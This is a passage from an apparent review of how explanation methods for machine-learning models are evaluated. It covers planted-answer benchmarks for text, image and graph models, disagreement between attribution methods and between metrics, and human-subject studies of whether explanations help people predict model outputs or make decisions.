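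| Method | Pattern absent | Pattern present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GraphMask | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.98 | 0.76 |

Gradient methods found patterns well but also highlighted atoms in about half or more of the molecules without one. SubgraphX and PGMExplainer rarely did this, though an explainer that gave every atom the same score would get a perfect 1 in the first column and 0.5 in the second. GNNExplainer's 0.67 is low for patterns as simple as a single atom or a ring. PGExplainer, which scores only bonds, ranked the relevant ones well (0.72) but highlighted some bonds in 98% of the molecules without the pattern.

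To check that the GIN used the patterns, Proszewska and colleagues replaced the relevant atoms with carbon and kept the original labels. F1 fell from over 99% to below 1% for the three single-atom tasks, from 99% to 9% for indoles, and from 94% to 40% for the screening patterns. The GIN also recognised single atoms and indoles almost perfectly in randomly assembled molecules. Counting only the GIN's correct predictions changed the node scores by at most 0.06, with one exception.

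The evidence is strongest for single atoms. An indole has eight carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom, so replacing all nine with carbon changes only the nitrogen. The fall in F1 shows that the GIN relies on the nitrogen but not that it uses every atom of both rings, so a faithful explanation could be smaller than the reference answer. The ring tasks had no such replacement test, and not every ring is needed for the answer. In a molecule with seven rings, any five are enough to show that there are more than four. Across GNN designs, explanation scores for ring counting rose with the model's accuracy (a correlation of 0.93), so a low score on that task can be partly due to the GNN.

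The scores for molecules without a pattern also need careful interpretation. A GIN could be more sensitive to small changes in nitrogen than in carbon even when it correctly predicts that a molecule contains no boron. A gradient map would then show the model's sensitivity accurately but fail the test. The map would mislead a chemist who took the highlighted atoms as the reason for the prediction, which is the use the benchmark is meant to test.

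### Whether the results carry over

Planted answers in general face two objections. The model may not use the cue, and a method that finds an artificial cue may fail on real data. Researchers can answer the first fairly well. Bastings and colleagues' accuracy checks are convincing evidence that a model uses a single-token cue, and replacing atoms is convincing evidence that it uses boron. Setting the weights by hand removes the doubt altogether, but the resulting networks are less like trained ones. For instance, the colour detector goes from no response to a full response within a single step of brightness.

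The second objection is harder to answer. Yang and Kim concede that success on their pictures guarantees nothing about natural ones, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. *AttributionLab* claims only that a single failure disproves the idea that a method works for every model of a given type. That claim is safe, but Yang and Kim's broader one has exceptions. The gradient norm was poor at finding pairs of tokens in the LSTM but excellent in BERT, a much larger model. In XAI-Units, Integrated Gradients had a larger error on a hand-built network in which some inputs cancel out others (0.175) than on a network that had learned the same task (0.060). Lee and colleagues suggest that the trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish.

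Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested transfer more directly, using methods that score how strongly pairs of units interact. They trained a small LSTM to recognise correctly nested brackets, such as "([])", until it made no mistakes. Each bracket should interact most strongly with its partner. They then applied the methods to a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically. The score is 1 if the expected partner always ranks first and about 0.5 if rankings are random. The methods replace missing units with either zeros or samples from other text.

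| Method | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, samples | English, zeros | English, samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing both units | 0.684 | 0.938 | 0.702 | 0.491 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 0.555 | 0.923 | 0.746 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor Interaction Index | 0.583 | 0.952 | 0.741 | 0.658 |

With all three methods, samples were better than zeros for brackets and worse for English. Settings chosen using the bracket task would therefore have been wrong for English. But the grammatical links are not a planted answer, and RoBERTa may not rely on them, so the reversal could also mean that the English reference was wrong. Jumelet and Zuidema call this difficulty the attribution generalisation problem and regard it as unsolved.

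One way to narrow the gap is to plant a shortcut in the user's own data and test with the type of model they use. Bastings and colleagues designed their procedure for this purpose. A developer who suspects a certain kind of shortcut plants a similar one, trains a second model, and picks the explanation method that finds the planted shortcut. The planted shortcut has to resemble the suspected one closely, because a method's precision can depend on the kind of shortcut. With the LSTM and full-length film reviews, the dot product had a precision of 1.00 for single tokens but 0.35 when a second token had to be present.

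## Why rankings of explanation methods disagree

Two explanation methods can rank the words of the same review differently, two tests can rank the same methods differently, and two benchmarks can lead the same user to choose different methods. These disagreements have different causes, so resolving one does not resolve the others.

### Two methods, one prediction

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. Most of them described disagreement as methods choosing different top features, ranking the same features differently or giving the same feature opposite signs.

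Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position on both lists. They compared the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. On COMPAS, a tabular dataset about criminal defendants, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This split is expected from the formulas, since the first pair measures slopes and the second estimates contributions.

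Disagreement looked worse on news texts, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Chance overlap explains part of the difference. For COMPAS, the researchers mostly compared the top 5 of 7 features, and two random lists would share 71% of their entries on average. For the news texts, they compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, so random lists would share only about 25%.

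On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of the picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suspect that the size of the unit matters. Their comparison changes the methods along with the unit, so it can't isolate the effect, but a picture with four pixels is enough to produce it:

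| | Left region | Right region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 4 and 0 (total 4) | 1 and 2 (total 3) |
| Method B | 0 and 5 (total 5) | 2 and 1 (total 3) |

The methods rank the four pixels in exactly opposite orders, yet both rank the left region first.

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) varied the model instead. They trained an LSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the same five text datasets and explained 500 test examples from each. The table shows the average Kendall's τ between pairs of methods.

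| Data | LIME and Integrated Gradients, LSTM | Same pair, DistilBERT | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, LSTM | Same pair, DistilBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

In a comparison of explanations for an LSTM and DistilBERT, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT ranked the words of short film-review sentences almost identically for one model and almost independently for the other. Across all five datasets, the average correlation between methods other than attention was 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP had an average correlation of only 0.28, even though both approximate Shapley values.

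The baseline may have contributed to the low figures for DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline. Bastings and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients located planted words in BERT much less reliably with the padding token than with the mask token.

Kendall's τ can also make disagreement look worse than it is, because it gives every pair of words equal weight. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, of which 2 matter, and two methods both put those 2 words at the top in the same order but each rank the other 18 at random. Of the 190 pairs of words, 153 consist of two unimportant words, and these contribute zero to τ on average. The methods agree on the remaining 37 pairs, so the expected τ is only 37/190, or 0.19, even though they agree on which words matter and in what order.

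### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

Neely and colleagues criticise the growing practice of citing a new method's higher correlation with established methods as evidence that it is faithful. They argue that a ranking captures only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. Unless the right answer is known, a correlation shows only how similar two rankings are.

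Methods can also agree on a misleading answer. In the earlier example where either of two cues is enough, the plain gradient and single-unit removal both give each cue a score of zero. A user who compared the two methods would become more confident that neither cue mattered.

How much explanation methods agree also depends on the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. In a linear model, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give identical scores. Training a network to be closer to linear would therefore make the two methods' scores more similar without improving either method.

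The same measures become useful when one of the two rankings is known to be correct. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) includes feature agreement and rank agreement among its tests of faithfulness and supplies artificial tables of data with known explanations, so the comparison amounts to a planted-answer test.

Practitioners rarely have a principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose KernelSHAP most often.

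### Different tests, different rankings

Anyone who chooses an explanation method by its test scores still has to choose which test to use. *VXAI*, a review from January 2026, sorted 362 publications on evaluating explanations into 41 groups of metrics.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice matters. Its benchmark, LATEC, applies 20 metrics to 17 explanation methods on photographs and medical images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which describe an object's surface as points in space. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six measure stability under small changes, and three measure simplicity. The benchmark uses three datasets and three model designs for each kind of data.

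On images, the attention-based method of Chefer and colleagues ranked first on three of the faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. For example, it ranked first on ROAD, which removes pixels, and 16th on IROF, which removes whole segments of the picture. The simplest method in the set, which covers parts of the image and records the effect, ranked anywhere from 2nd to 16th. The ranks of attention-based methods are also harder to compare with the rest because these methods work only on transformers, so their ranks summarise results from one model design, while those of most other methods summarise results from three.

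Klein and colleagues also tested whether metrics of the same type ranked a method more consistently than random rankings would. The metrics did so in only about 27% of cases for gradient times input and DeepLIFT, but in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP. On images, the faithfulness metrics mostly ranked KernelSHAP poorly, with a median rank of 15th.

An average rank doesn't show how much a method's rank varies between metrics. Among 17 methods, one that ranks first on half the metrics and last on the other half has the same average as one that always ranks ninth. Klein and colleagues therefore report the spread of the ranks along with the mean and median.

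Tests of explanations, like explanation methods, can agree and still mislead. The researchers' three simplicity metrics hardly ever disagreed. On images, they scored layer-wise relevance propagation as the simplest method and the smooth maps of the Grad-CAM family as much more complex, but to the researchers the maps suggested the opposite. The metrics agree because they all treat each pixel separately, which makes them favour a few scattered pixels over one compact region.

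The type of data changed the rankings too. LIME's average faithfulness rank was 14.7 out of 17 on images, but 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds. Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data, because they found it consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability. That description fits the image results, but on point clouds Expected Gradients had an average faithfulness rank of 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the middle.

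LATEC leaves out text because language has its own methods and metrics, which Klein and colleagues thought made a comparison on that scale infeasible. M4, a smaller benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2023, applies the same faithfulness tests to images and text.

### Which graph explainer is best

Different explainers have done best on different graph benchmarks. Personalised PageRank did best on GraphFramEx's artificial graphs. On B-XAIC, the best explainers were either gradient methods or SubgraphX and PGMExplainer, depending on whether the molecule contained the pattern. Longa and colleagues focused on the model, testing ten explainers on eight GNN designs.

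Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared eight explainers on node and edge predictions, using five datasets and about two million explanations. Their faithfulness measure, pertinence, removes edges in order of score until the prediction changes, up to a limit of 100. It then removes edges in random order and counts the share of steps at which the explainer's order had lowered the model's output further. Features get the same treatment, except that the test replaces each one with a value from an example of another class. The results for node classification were:

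| Explainer | Pertinence, edges | Pertinence, features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.52 |

A random order should score about 0.5, so GNNExplainer's ranking of edges looks hardly better than chance, but its ranking of features is nearly as good as the best. Guided backpropagation ranks edges well but features poorly, so if a benchmark scored only one of the two, its choice would determine which explainer came out ahead.

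Nerini and colleagues caution that pertinence counts ties as failures. If an explainer's order beats a random one at five of ten steps, ties at four and loses at one, its pertinence is 0.5, even though it lost at only one step. A score slightly below 0.5 therefore does not prove that an explainer is worse than random. Ties probably do not explain the whole gap between 0.54 and 0.87, because Integrated Gradients was scored by the same rule on the same predictions.

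What GNNExplainer was built to do may better explain the disagreement. Its masks largely follow the sign of an edge's effect, not its size, whereas pertinence also depends on how the helpful edges are ranked. Nerini and colleagues attribute the disagreement to GNNExplainer having no access to the model's internals and relying on random perturbations, but Ying and colleagues describe a method that adjusts its mask by gradient descent through the GNN.

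The curves also differ in length, because each one stops when that explainer's removals change the prediction. This took 37 edges on average for Integrated Gradients and 43 for GNNExplainer, so the scores do not all cover the same number of removals.

The benchmark by Nerini and colleagues omits several well-known explainers. They required every explainer to handle both node and edge predictions, support both classification and regression, score both edges and features, and have an explicit open-source licence, which excluded PGExplainer and SubgraphX. The benchmark also has no whole-graph tasks, such as classifying molecules, on which SubgraphX had some of its better results. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias. They recommend gradient times input as the default because it nearly matches Integrated Gradients with about a hundredth of the computation, and this recommendation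 is well supported for the methods and tasks they tested.

### Models that read images and text together

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, so their explanations have to cover both pixels and words. Agarwal (2025) argues in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* that explaining each input separately misses how the inputs interact. In one illustration, a model given a chest X-ray and a patient's notes predicts pneumonia by ignoring the X-ray and relying on the phrase "common cold". One method highlights the lungs and another highlights words in the notes, so a clinician wrongly assumes that the model combined the image and the text.

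This example is weaker than the general argument. If a model ignores the X-ray entirely, every pixel has a gradient of zero, and a faithful heatmap would be blank. The trouble comes when software rescales each map to its own maximum, which can make negligible scores look important. Separate scores do fail when the inputs interact. The standard measure of interaction compares the output with both inputs, with each one alone, and with neither:

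$$\Delta = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{image only}) - f(\text{text only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

| How the model predicts pneumonia | Both | X-ray only | Notes only | Neither | $\Delta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It needs evidence in both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Evidence in either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| It uses only the notes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As with the two cues in the section on gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values cannot tell the first two rows apart.

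*Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) tested eight explanation methods and a random baseline on three vision-language models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. It ranked all nine twice, once by removing and restoring image patches and once by removing and restoring words. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, with agreement on the order of 17 of the 36 possible pairs and disagreement on 19. On MMStar, a dataset of questions that are hard to answer without the picture, the correlation was 0.50.

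Ky and colleagues call this a collapse of the usual tests and attribute it to redundancy, because a model can answer some questions from the text alone. Redundancy is a real problem, but the low correlation may have a simpler cause. Scoring patches and scoring words are different tasks, and a method can be good at one and bad at the other.

Their replacement score measures $\Delta$ while removing the highest-scoring patches and words together, measures it again while restoring them, and averages the results. On average, the attention-based methods did best:

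| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| AttnLRP (relevance propagation adapted to attention) | 0.102 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 |
| Gradient times input | 0.090 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 |
| LLaVA-CAM and TAM (designed for vision-language models) | 0.081 |
| Random scores | 0.073 |

The order is statistically reliable, but random scores reach more than 70% of the best result, so the practical differences are small. The formula can also rank a random explainer above a perfect one when either input alone is enough. Suppose one patch and one word carry all the evidence. If the model needs both, an explainer that ranks them first scores 1, and a random one averages about 0.33. If either is enough, the perfect explainer scores −1 and the random one about −0.33. Ky and colleagues wanted to solve the problem of redundancy. They reduced its effect by choosing datasets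 designed to limit answers from text alone, but the score would be a poor guide on ordinary data.

With a planted-answer test, researchers don't have to infer what the model uses. For *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) generated grids of coloured shapes with questions such as "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?" They trained two copies of one model. The first copy's grids included blue pentagons on the wrong side of the circle, so it had to learn the spatial relation. The second copy's grids never had any there, so counting all the blue pentagons always gave the right answer. The second copy was 100% accurate on its own data but 49% on the first copy's. Its accuracy fell to 8% on questions that combined two spatial relations.

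One copy of the model had learned the relation and the other used a shortcut, so their explanations should differ. But MultiViz put about 44% of its total score on the correct objects for both copies. MultiSHAP put more of its score on those objects for the shortcut copy (69%) than for the copy that had learned the relation (62%). Its maps for the copy that had learned the relation marked every object with the right colour and shape, including those on the wrong side.

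The evidence against another method, EMAP, is less convincing. EMAP estimates how much of a prediction depends on combining the two inputs, and it attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's performance to this interaction. Belsare and colleagues count this as an error, but the shortcut model does combine text and image. It ignores where the shapes are, but it still has to get the shape to count from the text and find it in the image.

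### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Many of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only with respect to a particular model, a set of allowed changes to the input and a tolerance. The explanation's scores must predict the effects of those changes to within the tolerance, and the model must have encountered such changes in training. By this definition, as in Han and colleagues' analysis, nobody can say whether Integrated Gradients is more faithful than SmoothGrad without first specifying the allowed changes.

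The methods also have to explain the same prediction. This is simple for a classifier, but a language model may write a different answer each time it runs. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which compares methods on six sets of visual reasoning problems, generates one response per problem and has every method explain that response. The methods should also be tested on the same model. A comparison that includes attention-based methods can be restricted to transformers, or it can report each architecture separately. Pooling results across architectures is risky. For example, an average of Neely and colleagues' results for their LSTM and DistilBERT would not describe either model.

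Explanation methods are harder to compare when they score different units. For images, adding up the pixel scores within each segment allows pixel-based methods to be compared with segment-based ones. Positive and negative scores can cancel out in the sum, so the comparison also needs one rule for handling signs. For graphs, edges and features need separate rankings. The explanations being compared should also be the same size.

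The choice of baseline can change how methods rank. Integrated Gradients calculates its scores relative to a baseline input, and removal tests use baseline values to replace the features they remove. Using a black baseline for both is not neutral, because the test then shares the method's assumption that black represents missing information, which favours Integrated Gradients over methods such as SmoothGrad. It is better to repeat the test with several replacements, such as blur, noise and values from other inputs, and to report whether the ranking changes.

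The choice of settings needs the same care. Klein and colleagues tuned each method by looking at its maps. This is common practice and avoids tuning to the metrics, but it may favour settings that produce plausible maps. They checked that reasonable alternative settings hardly changed the ranks of their top five methods. A random explanation of the same size also belongs in every comparison.

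## Whether explanations help people do a task

The tests so far compare an explanation with a model, a reference answer or another explanation. None measures whether explanations help a chemist or a fraud analyst work better. Chaszczewicz argues that this gap helps explain why the tests keep giving conflicting results. Researchers built explanation methods without a particular task in mind, so there is no basis for deciding which test result should count.

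### Three stages for three kinds of data

Chaszczewicz describes the same three stages for saliency maps on images, attention on text and explainers on graphs. Researchers first demonstrate a method in a simple setting, without any guarantee that it is useful in practice. A stricter test then casts doubt on it. Later tests give conflicting results, and nobody can say which variant suits a given task.

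| | Simple demonstration | Critical test | Inconclusive results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Maps judged by eye | Random weights and labels (2018) | The verdict depends on the metric and the task |
| Text | Heatmaps of attention weights | Substitute weights and comparison with gradients (2019) | Attention matters more in some tasks than in others |
| Graphs | Patterns planted in random graphs (2019) | Flaws in those benchmarks (2021) | Different explainers win on different benchmarks |

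Surveys usually group explanation methods by technique, such as gradients or attention, rather than by purpose, such as debugging a model or supporting a decision. A mathematical guarantee doesn't establish that a method helps with a task if it concerns something else, as Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows for complete and linear scores. Chaszczewicz suggests either proving a guarantee about the task itself or designing a method for one use and testing it for that use.

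The pattern fits images best. The SmoothGrad paper acknowledges that it followed earlier work in judging maps by eye, because no correct maps were available. The pattern fits attention less well, because its inventors wanted better models and other people later read the weights as explanations. The third stage for attention also produced some answers. For example, the weights are more reliable when the model has done little mixing between words before computing them.

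Graph explainers fit the first stage least well. As Chaszczewicz notes, they were tested quantitatively from the start, and much of the later criticism concerned the benchmarks rather than the explainers. But they provide the clearest example of the third stage. *GraphFramEx* presents a decision tree that recommends an explainer for each metric and type of explanation. In its test on a new dataset, the best explainer was not in the tree.

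Chaszczewicz offers it as a hypothesis that the missing task caused the trouble. Three chosen cases can't show this, and many young research fields go through demonstration, criticism and dispute anyway. It is still plausible, because many of the disagreements in earlier sections were between methods designed to answer different questions, and we can only tell which question matters if we know the task.

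Explanations may still be useful when tests of them are inconclusive. Chaszczewicz advises treating explanations without task-specific guarantees as black boxes themselves, possibly useful but not to be trusted. For example, a flawed heatmap could still lead a developer to the source tag in the horse pictures, and the developer could then cut out the tag to find out whether the classifier used it. Researchers have to test people to learn how often explanations help in this way.

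### Predicting an image classifier's answers

In a common test, people predict a model's output for new inputs. If they do better after studying explanations, they have learned something about the model from them. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran this test with 1,150 people recruited online. After screening, about 240 remained in each of three scenarios, or roughly 30 per condition.

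Each participant went through three rounds. In each round they studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants also saw heatmaps from one of six methods while studying. A baseline group saw none, and a control group saw maps of whatever stands out visually in a picture, made without the classifier. Nobody saw a heatmap during the prediction phase, because a map that encoded the answer would have given it away. The usefulness of a method is

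$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied its maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who studied no maps}}$$

averaged over the three rounds. A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference.

| Maps studied | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
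| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Removing parts of the image | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the first scenario, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for the baseline group. The second scenario used leaves from two plant families that cannot be told apart by outline. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly in both scenarios. The control maps rule out the possibility that any heatmap helps just by making people pay more attention.

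No method helped with the third scenario, in which an ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where the classifier found evidence but not what that evidence was. A map that marks a fox's ears does not show whether the classifier responded to their shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, they found that methods were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked alike in the two classes. But with only three datasets, the correlation could come from another difference between them, such as whether the classifier followed a rule that is easy to put into words, as the husky classifier did.

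Scores from the deletion test did not predict which maps would help people, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative. This makes the deletion score a poor guide for choosing a method to help users. The test may still measure faithfulness, since a map can describe the classifier correctly and be hard to learn from.

### Weaker evidence for text

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with a classifier of film-review sentences, others with a network that predicts from a table of personal facts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In the first test, the students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's answers for new ones, then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. Half the model's answers were wrong, so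 students could not succeed by giving the true label. In the second test, they saw an input and the model's prediction, and had to say whether a given edit to the input would change that prediction.

With no explanations, the students were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on the table.

| Explanation | Change on reviews (points) | Change on the table (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
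| Anchor (a rule such as "if this word is present") | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Similar example from a prototype model | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Edits that flip the answer | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on tabular data was statistically significant, and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for the ten comparisons made. The results for text are too uncertain to show that explanations fail there. LIME's 95% interval on reviews runs from about −9 to +11 points, so a gain nearly as large as the one on tabular data remains possible. Participants also made all their predictions without explanations first, so practice could account for part of any improvement. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning each participant to only one condition.

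A list of word scores can fail to show that an edit will change a model's prediction. In one case, the model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, but switched to negative after an edit replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human". LIME had highlighted five words, including those three, but gave them all weights below 0.04, so its explanation did not suggest that replacing them would matter. After the students had seen explanations, only 7 of their 13 predictions for this item were correct.

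The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer. These ratings did not predict whether they would judge the edited input correctly. For reviews, a rise from 4 to 5 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Asking people to rate an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them do a task.

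Two later text evaluations used few or no human participants and provide weaker evidence. For *InterroLang* (2023), a system that explains text classifiers in a dialogue, six people predicted the model's answers, four of whom had co-written the paper. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) replaces people with a second neural network, trained to predict the first one's answers with and without explanations. To justify this, the paper cites earlier work in which such scores correlated with human judgements. But both evaluations provide the explanation for the same input whose prediction must be guessed. A neural network could learn to infer the prediction from patterns in the positions of the highlighted words that no person would notice.

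### Graph explanations and their readers

Studies with readers of graph explanations are scarce, and three that involved people relied on their opinions:

- For *GNNLens* (2020), a visual tool for diagnosing a GNN's errors, 12 people with experience of GNNs watched a demonstration, used the tool to look for the causes of errors, and filled in a questionnaire.
- For *GraphXAIN* (2024), which turns graph explanations into written narratives, machine-learning researchers and practitioners looked at six examples and rated qualities such as how understandable and convincing they were.
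- For *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025), the paper's own authors acted as the experts and compared explanations from their method, GSPELL, with GNNExplainer's on ten node-classification tasks. They did not know which method had produced which explanation, but people may well recognise the output of a method they designed.

None of these evaluations measured whether people predicted a GNN's answers or made decisions better with explanations than without them. Hase and Bansal's evidence suggests that high ratings would not be enough to show that they did.

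Graph explanations are hard to test on people partly because suitable readers are hard to find. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* notes that people cannot perceive graph data with their senses as they do text and images, and that large graphs can yield more explanations than anyone can take in. It takes a chemist to judge a marked molecule, and someone who knows the field to judge which neighbours in a citation network explain a paper's topic. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) describes a hypothetical drug-discovery review that needs a disease specialist, a biochemist and an AI expert at the same time, with the first two in different parts of the world. By contrast, Colin and colleagues could test a saliency method in one scenario for about $50.

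Some useful studies don't need experts, however. The people who learned to predict the leaf classifier's answers were not botanists. Lay participants could similarly study small molecules with substructures marked by an explainer, then predict a GNN's answers for new molecules. This would show whether the explanations help people learn the GNN's rule, but not whether they would help a chemist choose a compound.

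### Two studies with the same fraud analysts

Few people's job is to predict a model's output. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) cite an experiment in which success at such predictions did not show whether the explanations helped with a real task. They argue for testing explanations with professionals doing their own work.

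To test whether explanations help people do a task, a study needs a condition in which people see the model's prediction without an explanation. In a 2018 study, five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery more accurately when they had a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than when they had neither. The study had no condition with predictions alone, so the predictions could have produced the whole improvement.

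*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) included that condition in a test with three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed online orders that a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. The data were tables of facts about each order rather than images, texts or graphs, but the explanations had a familiar form. Each listed the six highest-scoring facts, in red if they raised the suspicion of fraud and in green if they lowered it. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study with the same three analysts in a more realistic set-up.

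| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy, 2021 (%) | Time, 2021 (s) | Accuracy, 2022 (%) | Time, 2022 (s) | Revenue lost, 2022 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order data only | 62.0 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 9.5 |
| Data and fraud score | 51.0 | 44.6 | 82.2 | 51.3 | 8.9 |
| The same with LIME | 58.6 | 50.3 | 83.2 | 57.7 | 11.6 |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 43.0 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 10.0 |
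| The same with SHAP | 59.7 | 45.7 | 81.9 | 67.3 | 9.7 |
| The same with random facts | | | 82.7 | 56.3 | 9.0 |
| The same with irrelevant facts | | | 81.2 | 62.2 | 9.7 |

In the 2021 figures, the apparent effect of SHAP explanations depends on the comparison. With the explanations, the analysts were 2.3 points less accurate than with the order data alone but 8.7 points more accurate than with the score alone. Without the score-only condition, the explanations would have seemed harmful.

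Chaszczewicz contrasts the two studies, reporting that explanations improved results in the first and made no significant difference in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the first study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues state that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Neither study therefore found reliable evidence that explanations made the analysts more accurate than the score did. The studies differ more clearly on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first and raised it by almost 6 in the second.

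Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once. Half the orders in the first study were fraudulent, compared with the true rate of 15% in the second. The analysts could now pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they do at work, instead of having to accept or reject it. Each condition covered 500 orders instead of 200 or 300, and two new conditions showed random or irrelevant facts in place of a real explanation. The main measure became the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. With $v$ as the value of an order, it is

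$$\frac{0.8 \times (\text{total } v \text{ of good orders rejected}) + 3 \times (\text{total } v \text{ of frauds accepted})}{4 \times (\text{total } v \text{ of all good orders})}$$

Accepting a good order counts as a gain of four times its value, because the customer is expected to bring in another three times that value later. Rejecting it costs only 0.8 times its value, since many customers pay another way or come back. Accepting a fraudulent order costs three times its value, which includes fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

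Accuracy is a poor measure of performance at the true fraud rate of 15%. Accepting every order would be 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts did in any condition. But if all orders had the same value, it would lose 0.15 × 3 / (0.85 × 4), or about 13%, of the possible revenue, which is more than the analysts lost in any condition.

By the new measure, explanations did not help significantly more than the score alone, and they slowed the analysts down. Real explanations did no better than random facts, although the analysts reported less confidence when the facts were random and irrelevant. They were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME and 24% with the score alone, even though LIME had the highest losses in the table.

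This is good evidence that general-purpose explanations did not help much with this job, but it comes from only three people. The conditions also ran in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation shown and the meaningless ones last. By then, the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. Because so much changed between the studies, nobody can tell which change reversed the effect of the score. In interviews, the analysts asked for explanations more specific to their work, such as how the highlighted facts related to their own past decisions. This fits Chaszczewicz's advice to design an explanation for a single use.

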